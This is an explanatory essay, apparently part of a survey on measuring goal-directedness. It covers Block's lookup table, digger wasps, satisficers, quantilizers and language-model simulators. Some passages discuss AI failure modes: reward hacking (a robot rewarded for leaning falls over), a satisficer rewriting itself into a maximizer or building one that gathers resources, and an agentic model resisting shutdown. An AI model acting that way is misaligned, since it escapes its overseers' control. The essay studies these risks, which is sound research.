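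Scoring plans instead of results might remove the reversal on the ice. The mouse on bad ice has two possible plans, turning right or turning left, and it always follows the better one. This scores 1 bit, the same as its MEG. But like MEG, the score would measure only how well the mouse chooses, and how often it eats would need a separate measure.

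## Lookup tables and fixed scripts that reach their targets

A mouse that always makes the better turn gets the same scores whether it works out each turn or follows a stored list. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this kind of difference can matter even if it doesn't affect what the system does or would do in other circumstances. Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, but the argument also applies to goals.

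### Block's table

Block argues against the view that a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. For the sake of argument, Block grants that someone can define "sensible" without circularity. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is also finite. In principle, a large team of programmers could list every one in which one side responds sensibly throughout.

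A simple machine stores this list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, so it counts as intelligent on the view in question. But it only matches strings, and Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Being able to respond sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

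Block extends the argument to robots. If a robot's senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, programmers could store a response to every possible sequence of inputs in a table. A robot controlled by this table could do everything a goal-seeking animal does, so any measure based on behavior alone would give the two the same score.

The table is too large to ever exist. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour of conversation holds about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A smaller table would store only one reply to each thing the judge might type. Only the judge's fifty sentences would then vary, so it would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, still far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case, so the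 machine only needs to be logically possible.

Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could require a system to avoid this explosion in the resources it needs. Block answers that this concedes the point, because it adds a condition on internal processing. It is also unclear whether a system would have to avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it long enough to get through a conversation. Humans might not meet the stricter requirement, and a smaller table with some clever tricks might meet the looser one.

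The computer scientist Drew McDermott (not the MacDermott who proposed MEG) reports a different reply by Copeland and Proudfoot in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). They argue that an impossible table matters only if Turing meant his test as a definition of thinking, and they believe he claimed only that machines that pass it in the actual world think. It seems right to limit measures of goal-directedness to the actual world too. If having a goal depends at all on processing, Block's argument shows that there is more to having a goal than behavior, but it doesn't show that behavior is poor evidence about systems small enough to build.

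A program's length can be evidence that it isn't a lookup table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) points out that a program that computes a function stays the same length however many inputs we test, while a table must grow. Suppose a program gives correct and different outputs for 512 inputs. A table of these inputs and outputs has 1,024 entries, and telling them apart takes 10 bits each, or 10,240 bits in all, so a 10,000-bit program can't be such a table. This calculation assumes that the table stores its inputs. A table that listed only the outputs in a fixed order could be less than half as long. Commenters on the post also note that most real programs mix computation with lookup.

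Another objection is that somebody must have thought of the answers. Block agrees, and says that if the machine makes a clever pun, the credit goes to the programmer who thought of it. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, by contrast, would be using its own intelligence. But Block adds in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident, without programmers, would be just as unintelligent, so the machine lacks intelligence because it does so little processing.

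McDermott disputes this too. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind, a program could turn it into a table by working out every answer in advance, without anybody inventing the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the model with mental states should also credit the table with them, and that the proper comparison with a person is the whole table, not the small program that searches it. This makes it harder to dismiss the table merely because lookup is simple. But the conversion is only guaranteed to preserve the answers, and Block and McDermott disagree about whether it also preserves the mental states. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

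### The digger wasp

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a popular example of an animal that follows a script. The wasp brings a paralyzed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the best-known version of the story, told by Dean Wooldridge in 1963, she did this forty times in a row. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behavior that looks intelligent.

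*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the forty repetitions to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported them in 1879. Fabre also found a colony whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials, but later retellings left this out. Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test (published in 1985) on 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backward. In another species, some wasps use the inspection to turn around.

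Digger wasps are flexible in other ways too. Keijzer describes experiments in which wasps inspected their nests and adjusted how much food they brought depending on how many caterpillars were left. More recently, Neuroscience News reported in *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* that digger wasp mothers keep track of up to nine burrows and deliver food with an error rate of 1.5 percent.

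Even the wasp in the story responds to where the cricket is, so she is not following a fixed script. A script would continue to the dragging step even after the cricket had been moved, whereas the wasp succeeds as soon as the experimenter stops moving it. She behaves more like a lookup table that has an entry for "cricket at the entrance, burrow not just inspected" but none for "this has happened thirty times".

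### Three robots in ten rooms

An example shows how the measures treat scripts, tables and planners. Ten rooms lie in a row, each with a left door and a right door. One door leads to the next room, and the other leads to a dead end, where further commands have no effect. The correct door is on the left in the first four rooms and on the right in the last six. The correct door in room 10 leads to the cheese. A robot starts in room 1 and has ten moves to reach the cheese.

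The scripted robot follows the list "left four times, then right six times" regardless of where it is. The table gives a command for each room number. The planner has a map and a description of what its commands do, and it works out a route before every move.

All three reach the cheese if nobody interferes. A robot that moved at random would get there once in 1,024 runs on average, so each success scores 10 bits of optimization power. MEG is also 10 bits, because a robot whose goal is the cheese has only one good command in each of the ten rooms.

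Suppose that after the fourth move an experimenter carries each robot back from room 5 to room 4 and allows it one extra move. The script continues with "right" and enters a dead end. The other two robots make eleven correct moves and score 11 bits. In another test, the experimenter reverses the controls, so that the command "left" sends a robot through the right door, and gives all three robots this information before they start, but only the planner can use it. The table shows the scores in bits. The two measures agree to within 0.002.

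| Robot | Undisturbed | Carried back one room | Controls reversed | Starting rooms that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Table | 10 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Planner | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The last column shows robustness, assuming the robots have enough moves. The table and the planner narrow ten starting rooms to one destination, a reduction of 3.3 bits, while the script does no narrowing. Robustness therefore separates the script from the other two, but only Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a policy adapts when the effects of actions change separates the planner from the table.

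Consistent failure got a high MEG for the mouse that avoided the cheese on a single turn, but it doesn't here. There are 1,023 ways to miss the cheese, so supposing that a robot's goal is to miss it hardly helps to predict its commands. If we reverse the controls in half of the runs and score all the runs together, the planner gets 10 bits on both measures, while the script and the table each average 5 bits of optimization power and get a MEG of 4.0. Pooling the runs therefore lowers a fixed policy's MEG, but not to zero.

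A bigger table could also pass the adaptation test. With twenty entries, one for each room under each setting of the controls, it would give the right command as soon as it received the new setting. But its designer would have to anticipate every change. If twenty yes-or-no facts about the building could affect each move, the table would need about a million entries per room, while the planner would need only a description of the twenty facts. Block's argument therefore applies to adaptation too, but the table soon becomes too large to build as the number of relevant facts grows.

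### Why a large table can look like an agent

Orseau and colleagues' classifier, which compares goals with input-output rules, classifies all three robots the same way after an undisturbed run because their commands are identical. Suppose the only candidate goal is the cheese, and the candidate devices have a separate command for each room. With the classifier's allowance for errors, ten correct moves have a probability of 1/11 under the goal. Their probability under the device mixture is 1/1,024, because the mixture starts with no information about any room. The odds that the robot is an agent are therefore 93 to 1, and they rise to about 257 million to 1 after ten identical runs.

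This happens even though the table is one of the candidate devices, because the observer has to learn each of its ten entries separately, while the single goal predicts all of them. With 10,000 rooms, a list of the commands could take 10,000 bits, but "it goes to the cheese" would be no longer than before. The odds would be closer if the observer also considered short scripts such as "left four times, then right six times", but this would not help if the sequence of doors were irregular.

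Observing the robots with reversed controls changes how the classifier labels the table. After one ordinary run and three reversed runs, in which the table gives the wrong command in room 1 each time, the odds are about 1.6 to 1 that the table is a device, not counting commands given in dead ends. The planner looks even more like an agent than before. The classifier can therefore recognize this table as a device if the observer includes situations in which the goal and the table lead to different commands.

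Orseau and colleagues give AlphaGo's policy network as an example of a purely reactive system that looks like an agent. It maps positions to moves much as the robot's table maps rooms to commands, but it can't literally be a table of positions. There are about 10¹⁷² ways to arrange black stones, white stones and empty points on a 361-point go board, and no network could store a move for each. If it plays well in far more positions than it has room to store, it must have captured some regularities of the game. This doesn't show that the network plans, because it could consist of a great many reflexes that work across similar positions.

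Orseau and colleagues discuss the case informally and did not run their classifier on it. The goal can be stated briefly, but to predict a particular move from it, the observer must work out which moves are good. An observer who plays go badly can still predict that AlphaGo will win. Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. MEG would also be hard to calculate, because it requires the values of moves many steps ahead. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method may be intractable for large problems.

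### Where the agency belongs

If the agency belongs to the network itself, as Orseau and colleagues' approach implies, one should measure the network with its weights fixed. The tests would cover ordinary positions, altered positions, and changed rules. This has the practical advantage of describing the system people will use. A network produced by accident would also get the same score as an identical one produced by training.

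Block attributes the intelligence in a lookup table's responses to the process that wrote the table. For a trained network, that process is training, which Kenton and colleagues also treat as the agent. Reversing the robot's controls before training would produce a table with the opposite commands, whereas reversing them after training makes the finished table steer the robot into a dead end. Measuring the process therefore requires training a new network for every change, and the results may be of little use in predicting what the existing network will do.

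One can also treat a system and the process that created it as a single agent, as Kenton and colleagues do with a thermostat. The measurement then depends on whether that process is still running. If engineers retrain a network every night, the network and its training process can together respond to reversed controls by the next day, but if they install the network in a robot and never update it, only the fixed policy can respond.

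There are 1,024 possible tables for the ten rooms, and only one leads to the cheese from room 1. Whoever wrote that table made a 10-bit selection, and when the robot uses it to reach the cheese, the result also scores 10 bits. Adding the two scores would count the same selection twice, so it matters to choose one and keep to it. A table generated at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the right one, but if it were, it would work on every run, so its later success wouldn't be luck.

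A system with fixed weights could be more like either the table or the planner, because the planner's program also stays the same when the controls reverse. Only the information it works with changes. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions over a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output, so that the measure would use more than behavior. Someone who looked inside the robots would find a map and a description of the controls in the planner but not in the table.

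## Satisficers and quantilizers

The three robots in the ten rooms all headed for the best outcome, but some systems are designed not to aim for it. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose value reaches a set threshold. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction q of the options drawn from a base distribution.

The American economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and used the word "satisfice" for it a year later. He saw no evidence that people making complex choices rank every possible outcome and work out which action leads to the best one, as economic theory assumed they could. He suggested a simpler payoff of 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one, with the boundary at the person's *aspiration level*. For example, someone selling a house might regard any price over $15,000 as satisfactory and take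 the first offer above it. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, in which the next sixteen moves could go about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 of these sequences.

The threshold alone doesn't determine what a satisficer does. Simon assumed that people take the first satisfactory option they examine, and admitted that their choice is hard to predict without knowing the order in which they look. He also expected the threshold, or aspiration level, to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find.

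Sometimes a threshold is the best policy. Suppose a seller will get two offers, each equally likely to be worth any whole number from 1 to 8, and must take the second if they refuse the first. The second offer is worth 4.5 on average, so the seller should accept a first offer of 5 or more. This satisficer is also a maximizer, and its first decision has the maximum MEG of 1 bit. But setting the threshold this well requires knowing the odds of future offers, and Simon argued that people usually don't know them.

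### Quantilizers and the bound on their costs

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents them as a way to formalize satisficing. They address the problem that a utility function may leave out things its designers care about. For instance, an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings might cause a crash.

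A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks among these in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer. One can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many actions from the base distribution and picking at random from the best fraction q of them, although this takes a lot of computation when q is tiny.

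Call the base probability of an action γ(a) and the quantilizer's probability Q(a). The actions it keeps have a total base probability of q, so their probabilities must be divided by q to add up to 1. An action on the boundary may get less than this, and all worse actions get zero. For every action, therefore, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

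Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is.

Suppose there are eight options, all equally likely in the base distribution. The one with the highest utility has a hidden cost of 80, and the others have no cost, so the average cost under the base distribution is 10. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 picks the costly option half the time, so its average cost is 40, which is the limit. A maximizer always picks it, for a cost of 80. If the base distribution instead imitates people who would choose that option once in 1,000 times, the average cost is 0.08 for the people and at most 0.32 for the quantilizer, but still 80 for the maximizer.

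No strategy that satisfies the bound for every possible cost function has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer. If all the cost falls on a single action, a strategy that satisfies the bound can choose that action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. The same limit applies to every action, so the best strategy is the quantilizer, which starts with the best actions and gives each as much probability as the limit allows until no probability is left.

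The bound helps little if the base distribution is dangerous. If people cause a disaster one time in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time and still satisfy the bound. The bound also weakens when a system makes many choices. If a system quantilizes ten choices separately with q = 1/4, a particular sequence of actions can become 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once keeps the factor at 4, but then the system has to plan all ten choices together.

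Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. Suppose the stated utility omits only losses, and these average at most k under the base distribution. A quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average stated utility minus k/q. For options worth 1 to 8 with a uniform base and k = 0.3, this lower bound is 4.2 for pure imitation (q = 1), 5.9 for q = 1/2, 6.3 for q = 1/4 and 5.6 for always taking the best option (q = 1/8). The bound is highest at q = 1/4 here, but a small enough k would favor maximizing and a large enough k would favor imitation.

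If the hidden part can also add value without limit, only imitation has a guarantee. The actions a quantilizer discards might then have enormous hidden benefits that offset enormous hidden harms in the actions it keeps, so the quantilizer can be harmful even when the base distribution is harmless on average. In the forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey adds that giving a maximizer a bonus for humanlike actions doesn't work as a substitute, because the maximizer still tends to settle on a single action, which might carry all the hidden harm.

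Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximize this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing system on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task covered by the guarantee. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximizing a flawed reward, but give only weak evidence that it improves on imitation.

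### Five choosers and eight options

This example uses the same eight options worth 1 to 8, with each equally likely in the reference distribution. As before, the best four score 3, 2, 1.42 and 1 bits of optimization power. The table compares five ways of choosing, with all scores in bits. The quantilizer has a uniform base and a q of one quarter, so it picks one of the top two options. Both satisficers have a threshold of 5.

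| Chooser | Average value | Expected optimization power | MEG for the stated values | MEG with any utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quantilizer | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.62 | 2 |
| Satisficer, random among the top four | 6.5 | 1.85 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Satisficer, always option 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Random chooser | 4.5 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |

Expected optimization power is a simple average. The quantilizer gets (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 bits, and the random satisficer gets (3 + 2 + 1.42 + 1)/4 = 1.85 bits.

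MEG for the stated values is 1.62 bits. The model of an imperfect optimizer makes each option a fixed number of times as likely as the next one down, because the options are evenly spaced. This factor has to be almost exactly 3 to match the quantilizer's average value of 7.5. The model then gives the best option a probability of 2/3 and the second best 2/9. The quantilizer chooses each of these two options half the time, so the average log probability of its choice is (−0.58 − 2.17)/2 = −1.38 bits. A uniform guess over eight options scores −3 bits, which is 1.62 bits lower.

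For the random satisficer, the factor is about 1.59, and the model gives the top four options probabilities of 0.38, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.09. The average log probability is −2.40, a gain of 0.60 bits. The satisficer that always takes option 5 does only slightly better than the average of 4.5, so the factor falls to about 1.1. The model gives option 5 a probability of 12.8 percent instead of 12.5 percent, a gain of only 0.03 bits.

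This satisficer has lower expected optimization power than the random chooser, although its average value is higher. Each step up the ranking adds more bits than the last, so the random chooser's occasional high-ranking picks raise its average a lot. It gets the best option one time in eight and scores 3 bits, while the satisficer never scores more than 1. A satisficer that always took option 6 would score 1.42 bits, which is more than the random chooser's average.

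Its MEG jumps from 0.03 to 3 bits if the observer allows any utility function over the options, because one that favors option 5 predicts every choice perfectly. This is the familiar problem of making up a goal to fit the behavior, and with one choice among eight outcomes, it can't be detected from the score alone. The last column equals 3 bits minus the entropy of the choice, so it measures only predictability.

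An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by lowering the value of option 5 to 2. A satisficer that goes up the list until it finds an option worth at least 5 would move on to option 6, but a system that prefers option 5 itself would still choose it.

### Scoring by the threshold

A fairer candidate for a satisficer's goal is a utility function that is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) encodes Simon's aspiration level as a function of this kind, in a machine-checkable form. With this utility function, four of the eight options tie for best, so both satisficers have a MEG of log(8/4), or 1 bit. If we also rank outcomes only as acceptable or not, both satisficers have an optimization power of 1 bit and the random chooser averages 0.5 bits, so the satisficer that always takes option 5 no longer scores below chance.

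Suppose the top fraction q of n options has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. By the same formula, the quantilizer's MEG is log(n/(qn)) = log(1/q), which is 2 bits when q is one quarter. Its MEG for the stated values is lower, at 1.62 bits, because the model gives option 8 a higher probability than option 7, while the quantilizer chooses them equally often.

But the quantilizer's threshold depends on which options are available. If somebody adds eight more options worth 9 to 16, the quantilizer picks from the four worth 13 to 16, while the random satisficer picks from all those worth 5 or more. A single threshold utility explains the satisficer's choices in both cases, but not the quantilizer's.

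A threshold utility also changes a chooser's attitude to risk. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 would choose an even chance of 1 or 7 over a sure 4, but would choose a sure 5 over an even chance of 2 or 8. Each gamble has the same average value as its sure alternative. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) treats this kind of switch as a sign that satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to maximizing, because the organism behaves differently once it has reached its target. On that view, a satisficer with a low MEG for the stated values still has a goal, but the observer tested the wrong one.

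### A base distribution that imitates people

The scores change if the quantilizer starts from human choices instead of a uniform base. Suppose people take options 1 to 8 with probabilities of 4, 6, 10, 20, 35, 20, 4 and 1 percent. The top three options make up a quarter of their choices, so a quantilizer with q = 1/4 takes option 6 with probability 0.80, option 7 with probability 0.16 and option 8 with probability 0.04. It mostly takes option 6 because people rarely take the two better ones. Its expected optimization power, measured against the uniform reference, falls from 2.5 to 1.57 bits, and MEG for the stated values falls from 1.62 to 0.44.

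Using the human choices as the reference distribution raises the quantilizer's expected optimization power to 2.56 bits, because people do as well as option 7 only one time in twenty. The result measures improvement over people rather than over uniformly random choice. One could also adapt MEG to start from the human distribution. Each option the quantilizer keeps is exactly four times as likely as it is among people, so with a threshold utility the gain would again be log(1/q), or 2 bits. The same holds for any base distribution in which the cutoff falls between two options.

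Developers of language models often use a softer method. They start with a model's usual distribution of outputs, multiply each output's probability by exp(reward/λ), and rescale the results. A smaller λ means stronger optimization. If the starting distribution is uniform, this is the same formula as MEG's model of an imperfect optimizer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyzes the case where the reward is only a rough guide to what people find acceptable. Optimization then also favors outputs with misleading features that raise the reward. In one simple example, it makes acceptable outputs rarer, even though the reward predicted acceptability in training.

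Unlike quantilizing, this method puts no fixed limit on how much more often the system can take an action than people would. Suppose people would take some action once in a million times, λ is 1, and a faulty reward gives that action 20 points more than every other action. The method multiplies its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the system almost always takes it. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 would take it at most four times in a million. However, the forum entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

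### Whether satisficers become maximizers

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer's modest scores might not last if it can change its own program. His example is a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, which it meets once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. A maximizer in its place would achieve at least as high an expected number, because it always picks the action with the highest expectation. The satisficer can therefore reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximizer, which may be easier than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

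One commenter objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that staying the same may not be enough to reach the target, whereas becoming a maximizer would be. But the argument usually shows only that the satisficer finds the change acceptable, not that it prefers it. Whether it changes then depends on how it chooses among acceptable actions. Suppose the random satisficer in the table gets a ninth action, which hands the choice to a maximizer. It now has five acceptable actions and takes the new one a fifth of the time, which raises its expected optimization power from 1.85 to 2.08 bits.

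Another commenter described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

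If Sally could choose a whole strategy beforehand and stick to it, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. She would plan to refuse the 9, as a maximizer would. Armstrong took this as further support, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because when several strategies reach the target, the satisficer could still choose any of them.

A different reply puts the threshold inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Sally's expected utility is then 8.5 whether she takes the 9 or the 10, so she has no reason to change. An agent like this would also turn down one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer would accept because the expected number of paperclips is 10. Armstrong answered that such an agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and might keep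 counting its paperclips obsessively to be more certain that it has enough. The two sides eventually agreed that their dispute was mostly about what to call a satisficer.

Preventing a satisficer from editing its own code wouldn't remove the danger, because it could build a separate maximizer instead. Commenters pointed out that this maximizer might keep gathering resources long after the satisficer's threshold was met.

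MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid this problem. Building a maximizer may be a good way to reach a threshold, but not necessarily to pick at random from the best humanlike actions. Under the cost bound, if people would hand a task to a maximizer once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 1/4 would do so at most four times in 1,000. If people did so a quarter of the time, the quantilizer might do so every time.

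## Imitators and simulators of goal-directed agents

A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates its base distribution. Suppose the base distribution is the behavior of one mouse that always goes to the cheese. A perfect copy has the same policy as the mouse, meaning it gives every action the same probability in every situation. MEG, average optimization power and the comparison of agents with devices depend only on a policy and its environment, so they give the same result for the copy and the mouse in the same environment. The same is true of robustness, as long as the disturbances don't reach inside the system.

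Many people would still say that the mouse wants cheese, while the copy only does what a mouse would do. To hold this view and keep trusting the measures, they have to deny that real copies are perfect, that a copy faces the same situations as its original, or that the policy is all that matters.

### Predicting an expert and acting like one

A system can predict an expert as well as possible and still act differently. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not of where the prize was beforehand. It correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2 and will always find the prize.

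If the predictor has to choose for itself, it opens a box at random and finds the frog half the time. But before looking inside, it predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box always held the prize in the records. The expert's MEG for getting the prize is 1 bit, and the predictor's is 0.

The predictor's mistake is to treat its own action as evidence. In the notation of causal models,

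P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" means that somebody set the action from outside the recorded process, so the action carries no information about where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert pulled the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. In two of three runs, a predictor that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm. In one of these runs, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty, although that arm paid out only five times.

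The predictor kept pulling arm 3 because it treats each pull, as well as each payout, as evidence about which arm is best. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm as if another arm is. Once pulled, arm 3 is three times as likely to pay nothing if another arm is best. Each unrewarded pull of arm 3 thus doubles this predictor's odds that arm 3 is best. A predictor that learns only from the payouts divides those odds by three. In three runs with this second kind of predictor, 14 of the final 15 pulls were on the best arm.

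Language models can make the same mistake, because the people who wrote their training text knew things that the text leaves out, such as their own intentions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a correction that the menu has tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again. They expect the effect to be negligible when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Otherwise, an expert has to show the learner what to do in the situations the learner gets into. Stored records can't provide this, because they show only what happened after the expert's own actions.

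To imitate an expert perfectly, a predictor must therefore have the same information as the expert and match its statistics. A predictor that lacks some of this information can compensate by learning from the results of its actions, provided it treats those actions correctly. Ortega and colleagues note that its policy then converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

### Situations the original never met

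A copy with the right information will still make some mistakes that take it to new places. Suppose it makes the same choice as the mouse at 99 out of 100 junctions. In a maze with ten junctions, it follows the mouse's whole route on about 90 percent of runs. On the others, it enters a passage that the mouse never entered, where it has nothing to copy. The mouse might be able to find its way back from there when the copy can't, even though their MEG scores on the usual route are nearly equal.

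A predictor can also outperform every agent it learned from. Suppose it learns from records of mice that walk at random, and each record lists where the cheese was, which way the mouse went and whether it ate. Every mouse in the records has a MEG of 0. If the predictor is asked to complete a record in which the mouse eats, it goes to the cheese every time and has a MEG of 1 bit. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) gives a real example, the Decision Transformer, which learned from random behavior but matched the best methods for learning from stored records.

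This trick requires complete records. If they omit the cheese's position, asking for a meal makes the predictor predict one, but it still chooses a side at random.

### One predictor, two mice

A language model imitates many people, and its prompt influences which of them it sounds like. A simpler example is a predictor that has learned from two mice, one that always goes to the cheese and one that always avoids it. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the predictor can see where it is. The prompt names the mouse to imitate, with each mouse named half the time.

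The predictor's MEG is 0 if utility may depend only on whether it gets cheese. It gets cheese on half of all trials, as a random walker would, so assuming that it wants or hates cheese doesn't help to predict its steps. If utility may also depend on the prompt, a utility function can reward getting cheese when the prompt names the seeker and not getting it when the prompt names the avoider. This function predicts every step, so MEG is 1 bit. The table compares this predictor with two others, one of which sometimes imitates a mouse that always turns left.

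| Mice the prompt names | MEG for cheese alone (bits) | MEG for cheese and prompt (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker and avoider equally often | 0 | 1 |
| Seeker nine times in ten, otherwise avoider | 0.53 | 1 |
| Seeker and left-turner equally often | 0.19 | 0.5 |

The predictor in the second row resembles a chatbot that plays a helpful assistant in most conversations. Someone who ignored the prompts would conclude that the predictor was an unreliable cheese-seeker, although it never makes a mistake. The third row shows that including the prompt doesn't give every predictor a full score, since the left-turner's own MEG for cheese is 0.

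The predictor with the full score in the first row may be a single agent whose goal is to follow its prompt, or it may be simulating two agents with opposite goals. MEG can't distinguish these descriptions because both predict the same steps.

MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model directly on the text it writes because some utility function fits any policy, a problem Shah pointed out. Suppose a model chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step and always gives the same 100-token reply to one question. A utility function that rewards exactly that reply predicts it perfectly, so MEG is 100 × log₂ 50,000, or about 1,560 bits. The score is the same whether the reply is a correct proof or the letter "a" repeated a hundred times.

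Adding randomness to the replies doesn't make the score informative about goals, because the score is then the maximum minus their entropy, as with the choosers among eight options. To learn about goals, an observer has to score an effect of the text, such as whether a program runs or a customer buys.

### What makes an imitator change

Two experiments on the icy floor use the causal test of Kenton and colleagues to distinguish a cheese-seeker from its imitator. Both assume that the mice keep learning and that somebody regularly retrains the imitator on new records of the mice.

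In the first experiment, the ice reverses under the imitator but not under the mice. The mice behave as before, so the records stay the same and retraining does not change the imitator. It keeps turning toward the cheese and usually slides away from it. In the second experiment, the ice reverses only under the mice. They learn to reach the cheese by turning away from it. The retrained imitator also turns away, but it usually fails to reach the cheese because the ice under it has not reversed.

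A cheese-seeker in the imitator's place would adapt in the first experiment but not in the second. The imitator and its training process together therefore don't count as an agent that seeks cheese. They may count as an agent whose utility is how closely it matches the records, since changing how the training scores predictions would change the policy.

The result changes if the imitator learns from mice that react to warnings. Suppose a sign shows which way the ice works, and the records include the sign. An accurate imitator then responds to the sign as the mice do, so it adapts to reversed ice without retraining. It passes the test for having cheese as its aim, at least for changes like those in the records. The training process still adapts only to the records, so under the causal test the process can have one aim and the behavior it produces another.

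### Whose goal it is

This division is central to the account in *Simulators* of language models trained only to predict text. The essay compares such a model to the laws of physics, which govern animals with goals but have no goals themselves. It calls the model a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*. The essay's *prediction orthogonality thesis* is that an accurate predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the predictor's own limit.

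If the model were itself an agent whose goal was to predict text or play roles, it should try to make its future text easier to predict and resist anyone who wants to switch it off. Training on existing text rewards neither behavior, because it doesn't use text the model generates and so can't score the consequences of that text. This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't show what the model learned. The essay acknowledges that its conclusions may fail if training produces a model with a goal other than prediction.

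Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reach a similar view and add that the model need not settle on one character. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and finally names a violin. The chatbot never chose an object and only kept its answers consistent with each other, so if the user regenerates the last answer, it may name a trumpet, which fits the earlier answers equally well.

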